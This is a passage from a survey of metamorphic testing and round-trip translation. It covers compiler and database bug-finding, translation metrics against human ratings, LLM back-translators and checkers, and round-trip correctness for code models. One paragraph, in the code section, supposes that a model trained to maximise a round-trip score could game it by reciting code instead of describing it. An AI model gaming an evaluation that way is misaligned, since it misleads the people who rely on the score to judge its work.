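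They also offer a theoretical reason why a few relations should be enough. A competent programmer's faulty program probably computes something similar to the right function, such as a slightly different polynomial. Two different quadratics agree on at most two inputs, so comparing a few values will almost certainly tell them apart. But this argument uses known correct values, which a metamorphic relation doesn't supply. For example, the functions 2x and 3x agree only at zero, yet both satisfy the linearity relation on every input.

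### The Hong Kong experiment

Zhang, Chan and colleagues measured effort as well as fault detection in *An Experimental Study to Compare the Use of Metamorphic Testing*. At the University of Hong Kong, 38 postgraduate students tested three open-source Java programs: a text search, an evaluator of true-or-false expressions and a sorter for financial transactions. They used metamorphic relations and assertions, conditions written into the code that must hold during a single run, such as "this index is never negative". The experimenters planted 674 faults and removed 98 equivalent mutants by hand.

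| Program | Average student, relations | Average student, assertions | All students together, relations | Median hours, relations | Median hours, assertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 60% | 40% | 98% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Expression evaluator | 63% | 39% | 95% | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Transaction sorter | 59% | 37% | 83% | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Relations found about 50% more faults than assertions did and took one to two hours more work. The average student still missed about 40% of the faults, which looks much worse than the results of Liu and colleagues. Part of the difference arises because Zhang and colleagues divided by all the faults that could be found, while Liu and colleagues divided by only those an oracle had found. The students also used only about 20 test inputs per program, compared with a thousand for Liu and colleagues.

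The choice of relation mattered more than the number of inputs. Four students wrote only one relation for the text search: if the program finds a word in a text, adding text at the end must not change the word's position. This relation never exposed more than 60% of the faults, however many inputs they tried. Some students with other relations exposed more than 80% with only four starting inputs. One of these other relations was that if a word first appears exactly where the second half of a text begins, searching only the second half must find it at the start. The first relation probably did worse because adding text at the end hardly changes what the program does before it reaches the word, so a fault affects both runs alike. Liu and colleagues cite earlier case studies in which good relations made the program behave very differently on the two inputs.

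Relations can themselves be wrong. Zhang and colleagues' introductory example gives sin(π − x) = −sin x, which has the wrong sign and would make a correct sine program fail on almost every input. When they also planted faults in the code that checked the relations, the average detection rate rose from 59–72% to 91–95%. They call this encouraging, but without a count of false alarms the higher rate is no evidence of better testing, because a broken check can report a violation whatever the program does, and one that rejected everything would score 100%.

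### How planted faults differ from real ones

Liu and colleagues also found three real faults by accident when they ran the students' relations on the original programs, before planting any faults. Those programs came from published code. One line of the matrix program set element 0 of a list instead of element 1, and 17 of the 22 relations exposed it. A line in the knapsack program added up the items' weights instead of their profits, which 11 of 27 relations exposed. Another line copied the wrong list element into the wrong variable, and 19 relations exposed it.

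These faults look much like planted ones, but they are also the ones the relations could find. Liu and colleagues corrected them and then treated the programs as correct, because every relation held. If a fault remained that no relation could expose, it became part of the oracle.

Mutation tools alter existing code, whereas real faults often lie in what the programmer left out or misunderstood. Suppose a programmer who thinks 1900 was a leap year writes a program to count the days between two dates. A natural relation to test is that the days from A to B plus the days from B to C must equal the days from A to C. The program will satisfy this relation for any dates, because it uses the same wrong calendar for every count. Zhang and colleagues defend planted faults by citing a 2005 study by Andrews, Briand and Labiche that supported using them in place of real ones. They note, however, that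 the study covered C programs and a somewhat different set of alterations.

Real faults are therefore better evidence, when testers can get them. Segura and colleagues counted about 295 faults that metamorphic testing had found in 36 tools by the end of 2015. Nearly half came from a single project on compilers.

### Compilers

A compiler turns programmers' code into machine instructions and usually rearranges it to run faster. This rearranging, called optimisation, sometimes changes what the program does. Such bugs are hard to notice because programmers who get a wrong result normally blame their own code.

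The obvious relation is that two equivalent programs must give the same results after compilation, but it is hard to produce programs that differ in interesting ways and are certain to be equivalent. Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, solved this by requiring equivalence only on the inputs they test. Their tool, Orion, works in four steps:

1. Compile a program P without optimisation, run it on an input i, and record the output and which statements ran.
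2. Delete some of the statements that did not run, at random, to make a new program Q. On input i, Q must do exactly what P did.
3. Compile Q at several levels of optimisation.
4. Run each result on i and compare its output with the recorded one. Any difference is a violation.

If programs P and Q give the same output on input i, their versions compiled by compiler C should too, so P(i) = Q(i) ⇒ C(P)(i) = C(Q)(i). The compiler has to produce code that works for every input, so it cannot ignore the parts of P that never run on i. Deleting those parts can change many of the optimisations it applies to the rest.

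One of the starting programs came from the test suite of GCC, a widely used C compiler. It filled some small records with numbers and passed them to a function that made ten comparisons, each of which would abort the program if a number was wrong. All the numbers were right, so none of the abort commands ran. Orion deleted five of them. The new program should also have finished normally, but it aborted after Clang, the LLVM project's C compiler, compiled it with optimisation.

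The original function had been too long for Clang to copy into the place where the program called it, but Clang did copy the shortened one. One optimisation then replaced the separate reads of a three-byte record with a single four-byte read. Another detected that this read went past the end of the record, treated the read as meaningless, and left out the instructions that filled the record in. The developer who fixed the bug called it "very, very concerning".

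In eleven months Le and colleagues sent 195 reports to the developers of GCC and LLVM. The developers confirmed 147 as separate bugs, marked 35 as duplicates and had not yet answered the other 13. They had fixed 110 by March 2014. Of the confirmed bugs, 95 made the compiler produce wrong code, and most of the others made it crash. In *EMI Testing*, Su gives a later count of 1,141 reports and 636 fixes from Orion and its successors.

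Almost all of the first 195 reports came from randomly generated programs that nobody would write by hand, but at least one of the bugs also affected real software. People later found that this bug, in GCC, broke the video player MPlayer.

Le and colleagues also tested CompCert, a compiler whose central parts have a mathematical proof of correctness. They found a few faults in its unproved front end and none in the proved parts. GCC and LLVM have no such proof, and the relation can miss faults in them. The expected output comes from the compiler under test with optimisation off, so if the compiler mishandles an expression in the same way at every optimisation level, all the outputs agree.

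Graphics drivers also contain compilers, for the small programs that compute the colour of each point on the screen. A tester can add code that should have no effect on the picture, then compare the images produced with and without it. The comparison is less exact than for ordinary compilers because correct images normally have small rounding differences, so the tester has to decide how large a difference counts as a violation.

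### Databases

A database can leave a row out of its answer without any error message, and in a large table the omission is easy to miss. In *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, Rigger and Su (2020) test for this by splitting a query into three. In the query language SQL, a condition such as "age > 65" is true, false or, if the age is missing, unknown, so every row falls into exactly one of these groups. A tester can therefore ask separately for the rows where the condition is true, false and unknown, and combine the answers. The result must equal the answer to the same query without the condition.

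In one report filed with MySQL, the whole query counted 25 rows and the three parts added up to 2,525, so at least one count was wrong. Rigger and Su found 175 bugs in widely used databases, including MySQL and SQLite, and developers fixed 125 of them. Only 77 were logic bugs, meaning wrong answers. The rest were crashes and error messages, which can be detected without a metamorphic relation.

Two different databases often return different results for the same query for legitimate reasons, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily indicate a bug. Slides for *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* quote Cockroach Labs, the maker of CockroachDB, as saying it could not use Postgres as a test oracle because the two systems interpret queries slightly differently. Testing a metamorphic relation within one database avoids this problem.

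*Detecting Optimization Bugs in Database Engines via Non-Optimizing Reference Engine Construction* (2020), by the same researchers, introduces another relation. It moves the condition to a part of the query where the database must evaluate it on every row and cannot optimise it. The number of rows that satisfy the condition must stay the same. The tests found 159 bugs, 51 of them in optimisation.

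### The bugs that nobody counted

We can't calculate a catch rate from the number of bugs found, because nobody knows how many bugs the program contains. But later bug hunts have found many that earlier ones missed.

Zhang and Rigger (2025), in *Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing*, tested five databases that other researchers had already tested with query partitioning and similar checks. Their relation replaces part of a query's condition with its value. If a query asks for students who scored above the class average, the tester first asks for the average, gets 85, and then asks for students who scored above 85. Both queries must return the same students. Zhang and Rigger found 24 previously unknown logic bugs this way, including one that had been in MySQL for 14 years, and the developers confirmed or fixed all of them. After analyzing the bugs by hand, they judged that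 three earlier relations could not have found 11 of them.

Query partitioning cannot detect some of these bugs. Suppose a database always evaluates 70 > 65 as false. A 70-year-old customer then moves from the "true" group to the "false" group, and the three groups still add up to the whole table. Zhang and Rigger found a real case in CockroachDB, which wrongly evaluated a certain kind of expression as true wherever it appeared in a query. Like the model that swaps "yes" and "no" in all its answers, the database is consistently wrong, so query partitioning would miss the bug no matter how many queries were run.

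Other bugs stay hidden only because nobody has tried the right input. *Scaling Automated Database System Testing* (2025) reports a bug in SQLite's text-replacement function that had gone unnoticed for about ten years. Earlier tools had already tested SQLite with the same relation, query partitioning, but it exposed the bug only when a new generator produced the queries.

Zhang and Rigger ran four methods for 24 hours on an old version of SQLite with known bugs. Query partitioning produced 103,103 reports, which traced back to 27 different bugs. Their own method found 25 bugs and missed 14. Each of the four methods found two to four bugs that the others missed, so a tester who left out any one of them would have missed those bugs without knowing it. Even this comparison leaves out any bugs that no method has found.

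A low count is also hard to interpret. *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Logic Bugs in DBMS Inner Join Optimizations* (2026) reports 27 inconsistencies in four databases but few in PostgreSQL, CockroachDB or SQLite. Those three may be better built, or earlier testing campaigns may have removed the bugs that this kind of relation can detect.

Researchers have responded by inventing more relations. According to *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* (2025), more than 20 papers at leading conferences have reported bugs found with hand-designed relations, and each new relation tends to target what earlier ones missed. The paper proposes having a language model suggest new relations and confirming each one with a formal proof before use. The proof shows that a correct database will satisfy the relation, but not how many faulty databases will also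 satisfy it.

### From databases to translation services

Compilers and databases suit metamorphic testing unusually well. The relations follow from the definition of a programming or query language, so a violation nearly always means a bug, although Zhang and Rigger had to avoid very large and very small decimal numbers because rounding caused false alarms. A computer can compare the outputs exactly and run thousands of tests an hour, so even a relation that rarely exposes a fault has many chances to do so. Developers can then settle whether a report was right by finding the faulty line, correcting it and checking that the violation disappears.

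Researchers have also applied the method to commercial translation services such as Google Translate, where most of these advantages are weaker. Unlike round-trip scores, their relations need no translation back into the original language. Three of the approaches are:

- **Structure-invariant testing** replaces one word in a sentence with a similar word. The translations of the two sentences should have the same grammatical structure.
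- **Referential transparency** requires a phrase to have the same translation on its own and inside different sentences.
- **TransRepair** also swaps a word for a similar one and checks that the rest of the translation stays the same. If it doesn't, the tool can repair the translation by using the variant that agrees best with the others.

None of these relations is exact. "She bought a red car" is "Compró un coche rojo" in Spanish, and "She bought a red house" is "Compró una casa roja". Both translations are right, even though changing the noun also changed the article and the adjective. A check that compares words would raise a false alarm here, which comparing grammatical structure would avoid. Context can also break the rule about phrases. "The bank" on its own is probably "el banco", but in "we sat on the bank of the river" it should be "la orilla". The comparator therefore needs a threshold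 for how much difference to allow, and somebody who knows both languages has to judge the reports. Many of the violations that Terragni's group checked by hand were false alarms, whereas the developers of GCC and LLVM had rejected none of the 195 reports from Le and colleagues.

Translation services can also be consistently wrong, like the database that misjudges 70 > 65. Suppose the service that gave the Kansas trooper "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" had also translated "Can I search the truck" as "¿Puedo buscar el camión?", with the same wrong verb. The two Spanish sentences have the same structure and differ only in the noun, so both structure-invariant testing and TransRepair's comparison would have passed them.

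## Round-trip translation compared with human judgement

Round-trip translation brings the text back into a language the user can read, so people who know only one language often try this check first. Researchers have disagreed for decades about how much the returned text reveals about the quality of the forward translation. Most studies score the round trip and the forward translation separately, then calculate the correlation between the two scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise together in a straight line, 0 means one score doesn't help predict the other, and −1 means the best round trips go with the worst forward translations.

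The dispute has mostly been about system-level correlations, which are calculated across whole translation systems, each scored on many sentences. Correlations across single sentences are usually much weaker.

### Free online translators in 2005

Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, wanted quantitative evidence on a technique that lay users relied on but specialists distrusted. Five free online systems each translated three French texts (two tourist-office websites and an extract from European Parliament debates) into English, and one English extract from the debates into German. Each text had about 100 sentences. The systems then translated their own output back into the original language, which gave 20 round trips.

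Somers scored the translations with BLEU, a standard measure that counts the words and short phrases a text shares with a reference version. He compared each forward translation with a human translation, and each round-trip result with the original text. The correlation between the two scores was −0.04. A second word-matching measure gave a correlation of 0.61, which he still considered far too low to be useful. For two of the four texts, the system with the best forward translation came fourth or fifth out of five on the round trip.

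He also tested whether a round trip could warn an author that a text was hard to translate. *Goldilocks*, some weather forecasts and a set of tourist phrases had better forward scores than three of the harder texts, but all six had about the same round-trip scores.

Somers blamed word-by-word translation, which these systems fell back on when they failed to analyse a difficult sentence. Reversing a word-by-word translation restores most of the original words. One sentence about a Russian court case came back from German beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us that the courts it released have". It scored 0.59 out of 1 because about two thirds of the original words were somewhere in it. A year later, van Zaanen and Zwarts reported in *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation* that using several translation systems did not fix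 the method.

No human had rated any of Somers's translations, and he gave this as a reason for some doubt about his result. For *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation*, Aiken and Park (2010) had a Korean speaker translate ten English passages into Korean and used Google Translate to make a second Korean version of each. Google Translate then turned both versions back into English, and an English speaker rated the results for comprehension. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.65.

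Later researchers cited this as evidence for round trips, but nobody in the experiment rated Google's Korean translation, the forward leg. Both English texts came from the same passages through the same Korean-to-English system, so their ratings would tend to rise and fall together even if the forward leg had no effect on them.

### Comparing meaning instead of words

*Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) argues that the fault lay in the metric used to compare the original sentence with its round trip. One test sentence, "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly", came back from German as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately". The meaning is the same, but BLEU ranked this round trip 1,947th out of 1,997. BERTScore ranked it 1,033rd. It uses a language model to turn each word in context into a list of numbers,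 and compares the lists.

Moon and colleagues used the systems entered in the 2019 round of WMT, a yearly machine translation competition whose organisers collect human ratings of the entries. They translated every entry back with Google Translate. For translation out of English, the system-level correlations with the human ratings were:

| Into | Systems | Round trip, BLEU | Round trip, BERTScore | BLEU against a human translation |
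|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 12 | −0.60 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Czech | 11 | −0.63 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Finnish | 12 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| German | 22 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gujarati | 11 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Kazakh | 11 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Lithuanian | 12 | −0.33 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Russian | 12 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Comparing meaning worked better than counting shared words in every language. For German and Kazakh, it also did better than BLEU scored against a human translation, but for Chinese it was almost useless.

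Moon and colleagues tried eight German-to-English back-translators and found that the choice made little difference among the best six. The BERTScore correlation stayed above 0.93 with those six and fell to 0.79 with the weakest system. They also noticed that some back-translators restored information the forward translation had lost. In one case, "Kim Jong Un" became "Kim" in German and was translated back as "Kim Jong Un".

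High correlations also depended on the sample including some bad systems, and they were highest for the languages in which the systems differed most in quality. When Moon and colleagues removed the weaker systems and compared only the best few, the correlations generally fell towards zero or became negative. Someone choosing between two leading translation services is making this kind of comparison.

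### Copied words

*Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives a different explanation for the early failures. The statistical systems of the 2000s learned word and phrase pairs from translated texts and commonly copied any word they did not know straight into the output. A copied word is an error in the forward translation, but it is already in the original language, so it comes back intact.

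Their example involved the words "reclassified" and "Biotech". Suppose the sentence is "The ministry reclassified the biotech firm", and a human translator's German version is the same as the second system's below:

| System | German output | Words shared with the human translation | Back in English | Words shared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies unknown words | Das Ministerium reclassified die biotech Firma | 2 of 7 | The ministry reclassified the biotech firm | 6 of 6 |
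| Translates every word | Das Ministerium stufte das Biotechnologieunternehmen neu ein | 7 of 7 | The ministry reclassified the biotechnology company | 4 of 6 |

The second system's German is perfect and the first system's is barely German, yet the first system wins on the round trip.

To test the explanation, Zhuo and colleagues trained statistical systems to translate between English and each of German, Czech and French. They ran the systems once with unknown words copied into the output and once with those words left out. The correlations between round-trip and forward scores ranged from −0.90 to −1.00 with copying and from 0.99 to 1.00 without it. A neural system, the type that replaced statistical ones, copied about half as many words, and most of those were names that are the same in both languages.

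This reversal is less complete than the ordinary correlations suggest. Zhuo and colleagues also calculated rank correlations, which measure only whether two scores put the systems in the same order. For German to English without copying, the rank correlation was 0.20, although the ordinary correlation was 1.00. This can happen when most systems have nearly equal scores and one or two outliers largely determine the ordinary correlation. The forward scores were again BLEU scores, so the experiment doesn't show that round-trip scores agree with human judgement when there is no copying.

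Copying can't be the whole explanation either. All the 2019 entries that Moon and colleagues tested were neural systems, yet round-trip scores based on word matching still ranked the Chinese, Czech and Lithuanian entries in roughly the reverse of the human order.

Zhuo and colleagues then predicted the forward BLEU scores of neural systems from their round-trip scores, using ten language pairs from the 2020 competition. The average correlation was 0.58 when the round trip started in the source language, as a user's does, and 0.86 when it started in the target language. To use the second kind of round trip, an English speaker sending a message in Spanish would have to translate some other Spanish text into English and back. This could help her choose a translation service, but it would not test her message.

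They also entered two copying systems in a simulated contest against three honest ones. When each system translated its own output back, the resulting ranking correlated at −0.30 with the true one. When all the competitors translated every system's output back and the scores were averaged, the correlation rose to 0.98, and the method identified both copiers every time. This makes copying easy to expose, at least when most of the competitors are honest.

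### From systems to single sentences

A user checking a single translation needs to know how well the round-trip score works on individual outputs. Moon and colleagues also tested how often it picked the better of two translations of the same sentence, as judged by human ratings. Their figures imply that BERTScore chose correctly about 60% of the time for English to German, the pair with the system-level correlation of 0.95. It was right about 79% of the time for English to Kazakh, 53% for English to Chinese, and 46% for German to English, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

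Crone, Power and Weldon (2020), in *Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, found an even weaker relationship. They used 7,000 English Wikipedia sentences with German machine translations, each rated by at least three people. They translated the German back with Google Translate and compared the result with the original English in seven ways. The correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.05 for BLEU to 0.11 for the best language model.

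Suppose a user keeps only the tenth of the sentences with the best round-trip scores. With a correlation of 0.11, and if both round-trip and human scores follow a bell curve, the average translation in that tenth is better than about 58% of all the translations, compared with 50% if the tenth were chosen at random. So a user of an English-to-German service learns very little about a single sentence from a good round-trip score, even if the same score ranks the services almost perfectly.

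Some of the weakness comes from the human ratings. Raters gave 87 out of 100 to a German output that lost nearly the whole sentence and repeated a name. They were probably right in another case, where Crone and colleagues thought them too harsh. A sentence about a wrestler who "vacated" a title was translated into German with "verließ", which came back into English as "left". To say that he "left" the title is a little odd in English but easy to understand. German speakers use *verlassen* for leaving a place or a person, not for giving up a title. The raters gave the German sentence 12.7 for this fault, which hardly shows in the English version.

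### What the comparator misses

A round-trip check can fail because the comparator does not detect a clear difference between the original and the returned text. Researchers measure this with challenge sets, collections of sentences with small, deliberate changes of meaning.

Moon and colleagues tried their comparators on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs, many of which have nearly the same words in a different order. In one pair, the first sentence says that Southport Tower is the first new tower at the southern end of the Macleod Trail in almost 20 years, and the second swaps the two names. Out of 8,000 pairs, BLEU ranked this one the 2,942nd most similar, and BERTScore ranked it 7,505th. But BERTScore was far from reliable on the set as a whole. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of true paraphrases from false ones, it scored 0.72 on sentences from Wikipedia and 0.51 on questions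 from the website Quora.

Newer language models can still miss small changes. Oksanen, whose farm-machinery manuals appeared earlier, planted 5,332 errors in translations into 24 languages. The errors included changed numbers and units, words replaced by their opposites, dropped negations, and "must" weakened to "should". He then had Clef, a 2026 language model, judge whether each back-translation still matched the English original. Clef treated most pairs of "must" and "should" as equivalent, and it agreed with Oksanen's own reading of the weakened obligations only 44% of the time. Across all the types of error he checked by hand, Clef agreed with him 66% of the time, compared with 85% for simple rules that searched for the altered words.

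The result of his experiment depended on the comparator. Training the back-translator on the manufacturer's manuals cut the share of visible errors by 20 percentage points as measured by the simple rules, but raised it by 4 points as measured by Clef's judgements. A company that relied on Clef would have seen no sign that its back-translations had become less safe.

No comparator can help if the back leg removes the error before the comparison. Somers gave the phrase "tit for tat" to Babelfish, one of the free services of the time, for translation into Portuguese:

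1. Babelfish took "tit" as the name of the bird and wrote *melharuco*.
2. It translated "for" as *para o* and copied "tat", which it did not know.
3. The result, *melharuco para o tat*, means nothing in Portuguese.
4. On the way back, the bird became "tit" again and "tat" stayed as it was, so the user saw "tit for tat".

Current systems translate this idiom correctly, but the first step can still happen with any word that has two meanings. The sentence about students' behaviour is a less obvious example. The system translated "students" into German as *Schüler* (school pupils), while the human translator used *Studenten* (university students). Both come back into English as "students". If the article was about a university, the German was wrong, and even a perfect comparison of the two English sentences would not have revealed the error.

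### Language models as translators

Most results from before 2025 describe systems that large language models have since replaced. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, tested three open models, each with and without a reasoning stage before the answer. The models translated English texts into seven languages and back. Another language model deducted points for each error in the returned English, and a text passed if it scored at least 80. The models' pass rates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their ratings on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers.

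With six models, a correlation of 0.94 means the two rankings differ by a single swap between neighbours. Agreement this close would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, but it is a system-level result from only six models, two from each of three families. In addition, LMArena votes measure how much people like a model's answers in general, not whether its translations are accurate.

In the main benchmark, which is harder, each text passes through four languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, before it returns to English. Google's Gemini 3 Flash passed 97% of the time when all four languages were widely written. On two routes that included languages such as Hausa, Amharic and Quechua, it passed 59% of the time, and the next best model passed 32%. Gaps this large help in choosing a model, but a failure doesn't show which of the five translations went wrong.

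Skorobogat and colleagues also addressed the old objection that a round trip can hide errors. They wrote 60 difficult sentences with idioms, ambiguous words and changes of tone, and found that the models ranked in nearly the same order as on the main benchmark. They conclude that current models, when told to translate faithfully, reproduce awkward phrasing on the way back rather than repair it. But the difficult sentences were also scored by round trip, so a model that translated an idiom literally in both directions would score well, and only a reader of the middle language would notice the error.

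Oksanen's experiment gives the claim some independent support, because he knew where the errors were. Before any training on the manuals, his small back-translator preserved nearly all the changed numbers and weakened obligations in the English. It did worse with negations (85%) and with words replaced by their opposites (70%). So a general-purpose language model can be a fairly faithful back-translator, but it still too often turns "switch on" into "switch off" when a manual would normally say "switch off".

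*M-GATE* (2026) is a benchmark in which a model translates 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back. The back-translation is a separate request with no context from the first. *M-GATE* acknowledges that the resulting score mixes forward and backward translation quality.

### Checking the translation directly

The alternative is to leave out the back leg. In direct quality estimation, a model reads the original and the translation together and predicts how a human would rate the translation. Zhuo and colleagues compared the two approaches on single sentences from the WMT competitions of 2015 to 2021:

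| Correlation with human ratings | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip scores | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Direct quality estimation | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Both combined | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Direct estimation was clearly better, and adding the round trip helped little. The 0.44 is well above the 0.11 that Crone and colleagues found for the same language pair. One likely reason is that the WMT sentences came from many systems, so differences between good and bad systems could have raised the figure.

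Direct estimation also has weaknesses. In 2021, WMT ran a contest in detecting critical errors, such as a removed negation in a safety warning. According to Oksanen's review, the best entry for English to German scored only 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The task has not become easy since then. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) cites the findings of WMT's 2025 evaluation contest, which are subtitled "Linguistic diversity is challenging and references still help". A reference is a human translation to compare with, which users who need a translation checked don't have.

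Oksanen's manuals allow a comparison on planted errors in 2026. Besides the back-translator, he trained a second copy of the same small language model as a direct checker, which answered either "Same meaning" or with a note of what differed. The table shows the share of planted errors that each one revealed:

| Planted error | Back-translation, before training | Back-translation, after training | Direct checker, after training |
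|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 97% | 93% | 85% |
| Unit | 100% | 88% | 62% |
| Opposite word | 70% | 60% | 93% |
| Weakened obligation | 94% | 30% | 96% |
| Dropped negation | 85% | 66% | 98% |

The columns measure slightly different things. The checker had to flag the error itself, whereas a back-translation counted as a success if the altered word appeared in it, and the rules specified which word to look for. A tired engineer reading many pages of English would miss some of those words.

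The checker's success depended on training with planted errors. Before training, it flagged 19% of the passages with errors and 19% of the unaltered ones, so it was no better than guessing. Training taught it to detect particular kinds of change better than differences in general. It missed every case where a tightening torque in "Nm" became "N", because its training errors had involved other units. A simple program that compared the numbers and units in the two texts, without a language model, caught all of these errors, but it also flagged 38% of harmless edits, such as a different thousands separator.

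The checker did far worse on real translations. It flagged 20 of the 500 unaltered Finnish passages in one manual, and Oksanen, who reads Finnish, found a real difference in only one of them. The others used normal Finnish ways of expressing an obligation or a prohibition. He also read 20 passages that the checker had not flagged and found that two differed from the English, one because the texts had been matched up wrongly. These samples are tiny, but in them flagged passages were no more likely to differ from the English than unflagged ones. A checker can therefore catch over 90% of planted errors even when nearly all its alerts on real translations are false.

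### Back-translation at work

Doctors already use back-translation, and *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* tested how well it works for them in a trial with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians decided whether to give patients each of 28 sentences that Google Translate had translated into Chinese. They first decided without help. Then 35 saw a back-translation of each sentence, and the other 30 saw a label from a direct quality estimator, such as "the translation retains most of the meaning".

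The physicians with the quality labels made better decisions overall, but those with back-translations were better at catching errors that could seriously harm a patient. The estimator gave its best label to two of the nine translations that bilingual physicians judged at least moderately dangerous. A label also doesn't show what is wrong, whereas a physician can see the danger at once if a back-translation contains a garbled drug name. The researchers deliberately chose error-prone sentences. In an earlier study of discharge instructions that they cite, 8% of the sentences translated into Chinese and 2% of those translated into Spanish carried a risk of significant harm.

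Evidence from other users is mixed. In an experiment where people booked hotel rooms in a language they did not speak, back-translation made them much more confident but did not improve their translations. Oksanen describes a study in which English speakers decided whether Spanish translations were fit to share. Back-translation improved their decisions more than any other aid, and people who saw back-translations relied on bad translations less often than those who saw a language model's explanation of the errors (7.2% against 13.3%).

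Researchers have used back-translation to validate translations since at least 1970, when Richard Brislin published an influential paper on it. Professional opinion has been less favourable. Aiken and Park quote a 2004 commentary that rejected back-translation as quality control but allowed it for technical documents when nobody who reads the target language is available.

For instruction manuals, the international standard IEC/IEEE 82079-1 recommends that a translator review each translation. The reviewer should know the product, be fluent in both languages and be a native speaker of the target language. Oksanen argues that an automatic checker can show the reviewer where to look first, but that the passages it does not flag still need reading. Knowing the product can also help the reviewer catch errors in the original. If the English manual gives the wrong torque for a bolt, a faithful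 translation repeats it, and neither a back-translation nor a direct comparison of the two texts will reveal the mistake.

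## Round trips through code, formal statements and edited documents

Comparing the original with the returned text is a weak point of round-trip translation, because a small change of wording can matter a great deal or not at all. The comparison is easier with code, because a tester can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and see whether the results match.

### Describing code and writing it again

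Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, used this to measure how well language models write programs, without paying people to write test problems. Their test has four steps:

1. Take a piece of working code from a program that comes with unit tests, which check that it gives the right results for particular inputs.
2. Ask a model to describe the code in English, in at most 128 characters.
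3. Delete the code, put the description in its place, and ask the same model to write code that fits it.
4. Run the unit tests. The round trip succeeds if the new code passes all of them.

Call the original code x, the description y and the new code x̂. Let sim(x̂, x) be 1 if the new code passes every test and 0 otherwise. With M for the forward leg and M⁻¹ for the back leg, round-trip correctness is

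RTC(x) = E[ sim(x̂, x) ], where y ~ M(x) and x̂ ~ M⁻¹(y).

E is the average over the descriptions and programs the model might produce. In practice, the model wrote three descriptions and one program from each, so a piece of code scored 2/3 if two of the three programs were correct.

Some code is easy to guess. A function called "is_even" hardly needs a description, so a model could rewrite it correctly however badly it had described it. To allow for this, Allamanis and colleagues replace the description with an uninformative note ε, "TODO: Implement.", and subtract the success rate that the model reaches with that note alone. They call the difference the forward lift:

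L(x) = RTC(x) − E[ sim(x̂₀, x) ], where x̂₀ ~ M⁻¹(ε).

They tried both measures on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with human-written descriptions. The standard score is the share of problems a model solves from those descriptions.

| Model | Standard score | Round trip | With no description | Forward lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | 8.5% | −0.2 |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 29.3% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 3.3 |
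| PaLM 2-S* | 37.6% | 18.3% | 8.5% | 9.8 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4% | 18.9% | 15.2% | 3.7 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3% | 31.7% | 11.0% | 20.7 |
| Gemini v1 Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 15.2% | 19.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 9.8% | 30.4 |

The round-trip and standard scores have a correlation of 0.96, and Allamanis and colleagues found the same figure on a set of data-science problems. The three PaLM models are all the same size, so the agreement isn't just due to larger models doing better at everything. Gemini Nano 2 and PaLM 2-S* have almost the same round-trip score, but the forward lift shows that Nano could have reached four fifths of its score without any description.

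These are system-level results from seven models that are now old, and the same figures are much less encouraging for checking a single piece of code. The original HumanEval solutions were all correct, but even the best model's round trip failed about 60% of the time, and each failure would have wrongly flagged correct code. The same model failed only 24% of the time when it worked from the human descriptions, which were longer and included examples. Many of the failures therefore came from descriptions that left something out.

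Allamanis and colleagues warn that a model could earn a perfect score by reciting the code instead of describing it, because the back leg would then only have to copy it out. They think this is unlikely in ordinary models but could arise naturally if developers trained a model to maximise the round-trip score. The forward lift would not expose this, because a recited program gives the back leg everything it needs and so makes the lift as high as possible. The 128-character limit helps with long passages, but a larger test on 77 open-source projects used pieces of code between 32 and 384 characters long, and the shorter ones would have fitted whole.

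### Round trips that repair bugs

A person who asks a model for a program usually needs a round trip that starts and ends in English. The model writes code from the request, then explains what the code does in response to a second request. If the explanation matches the original request, the code looks right. This check works only if the explanation reflects any bugs in the code.

Vallecillos Ruiz, Grishina and colleagues, in *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested whether a round trip could repair bugs in 164 Java functions, each with one planted bug. GPT-4 wrote documentation for each function without being told about the bug, then wrote a new function from that documentation and the original function's name and inputs. For 100 of the 164 functions, at least one of several attempts passed all the tests, and a manual review found that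 97 of these repairs were correct.

They suggest that language models tend to replace rare patterns with common ones, and that common code is mostly free of bugs. Oksanen's back-translator did something similar when it turned "should" back into "must".

In one example, a function was supposed to return the differences between two lists of numbers, but the buggy version divided the numbers instead of subtracting them. A model described the buggy function as returning "the difference between the two arrays", then used that description to write a function that subtracted correctly. If a programmer had asked for the differences and received the buggy version, the model's explanation would have matched the request and the bug would have stayed in the code.

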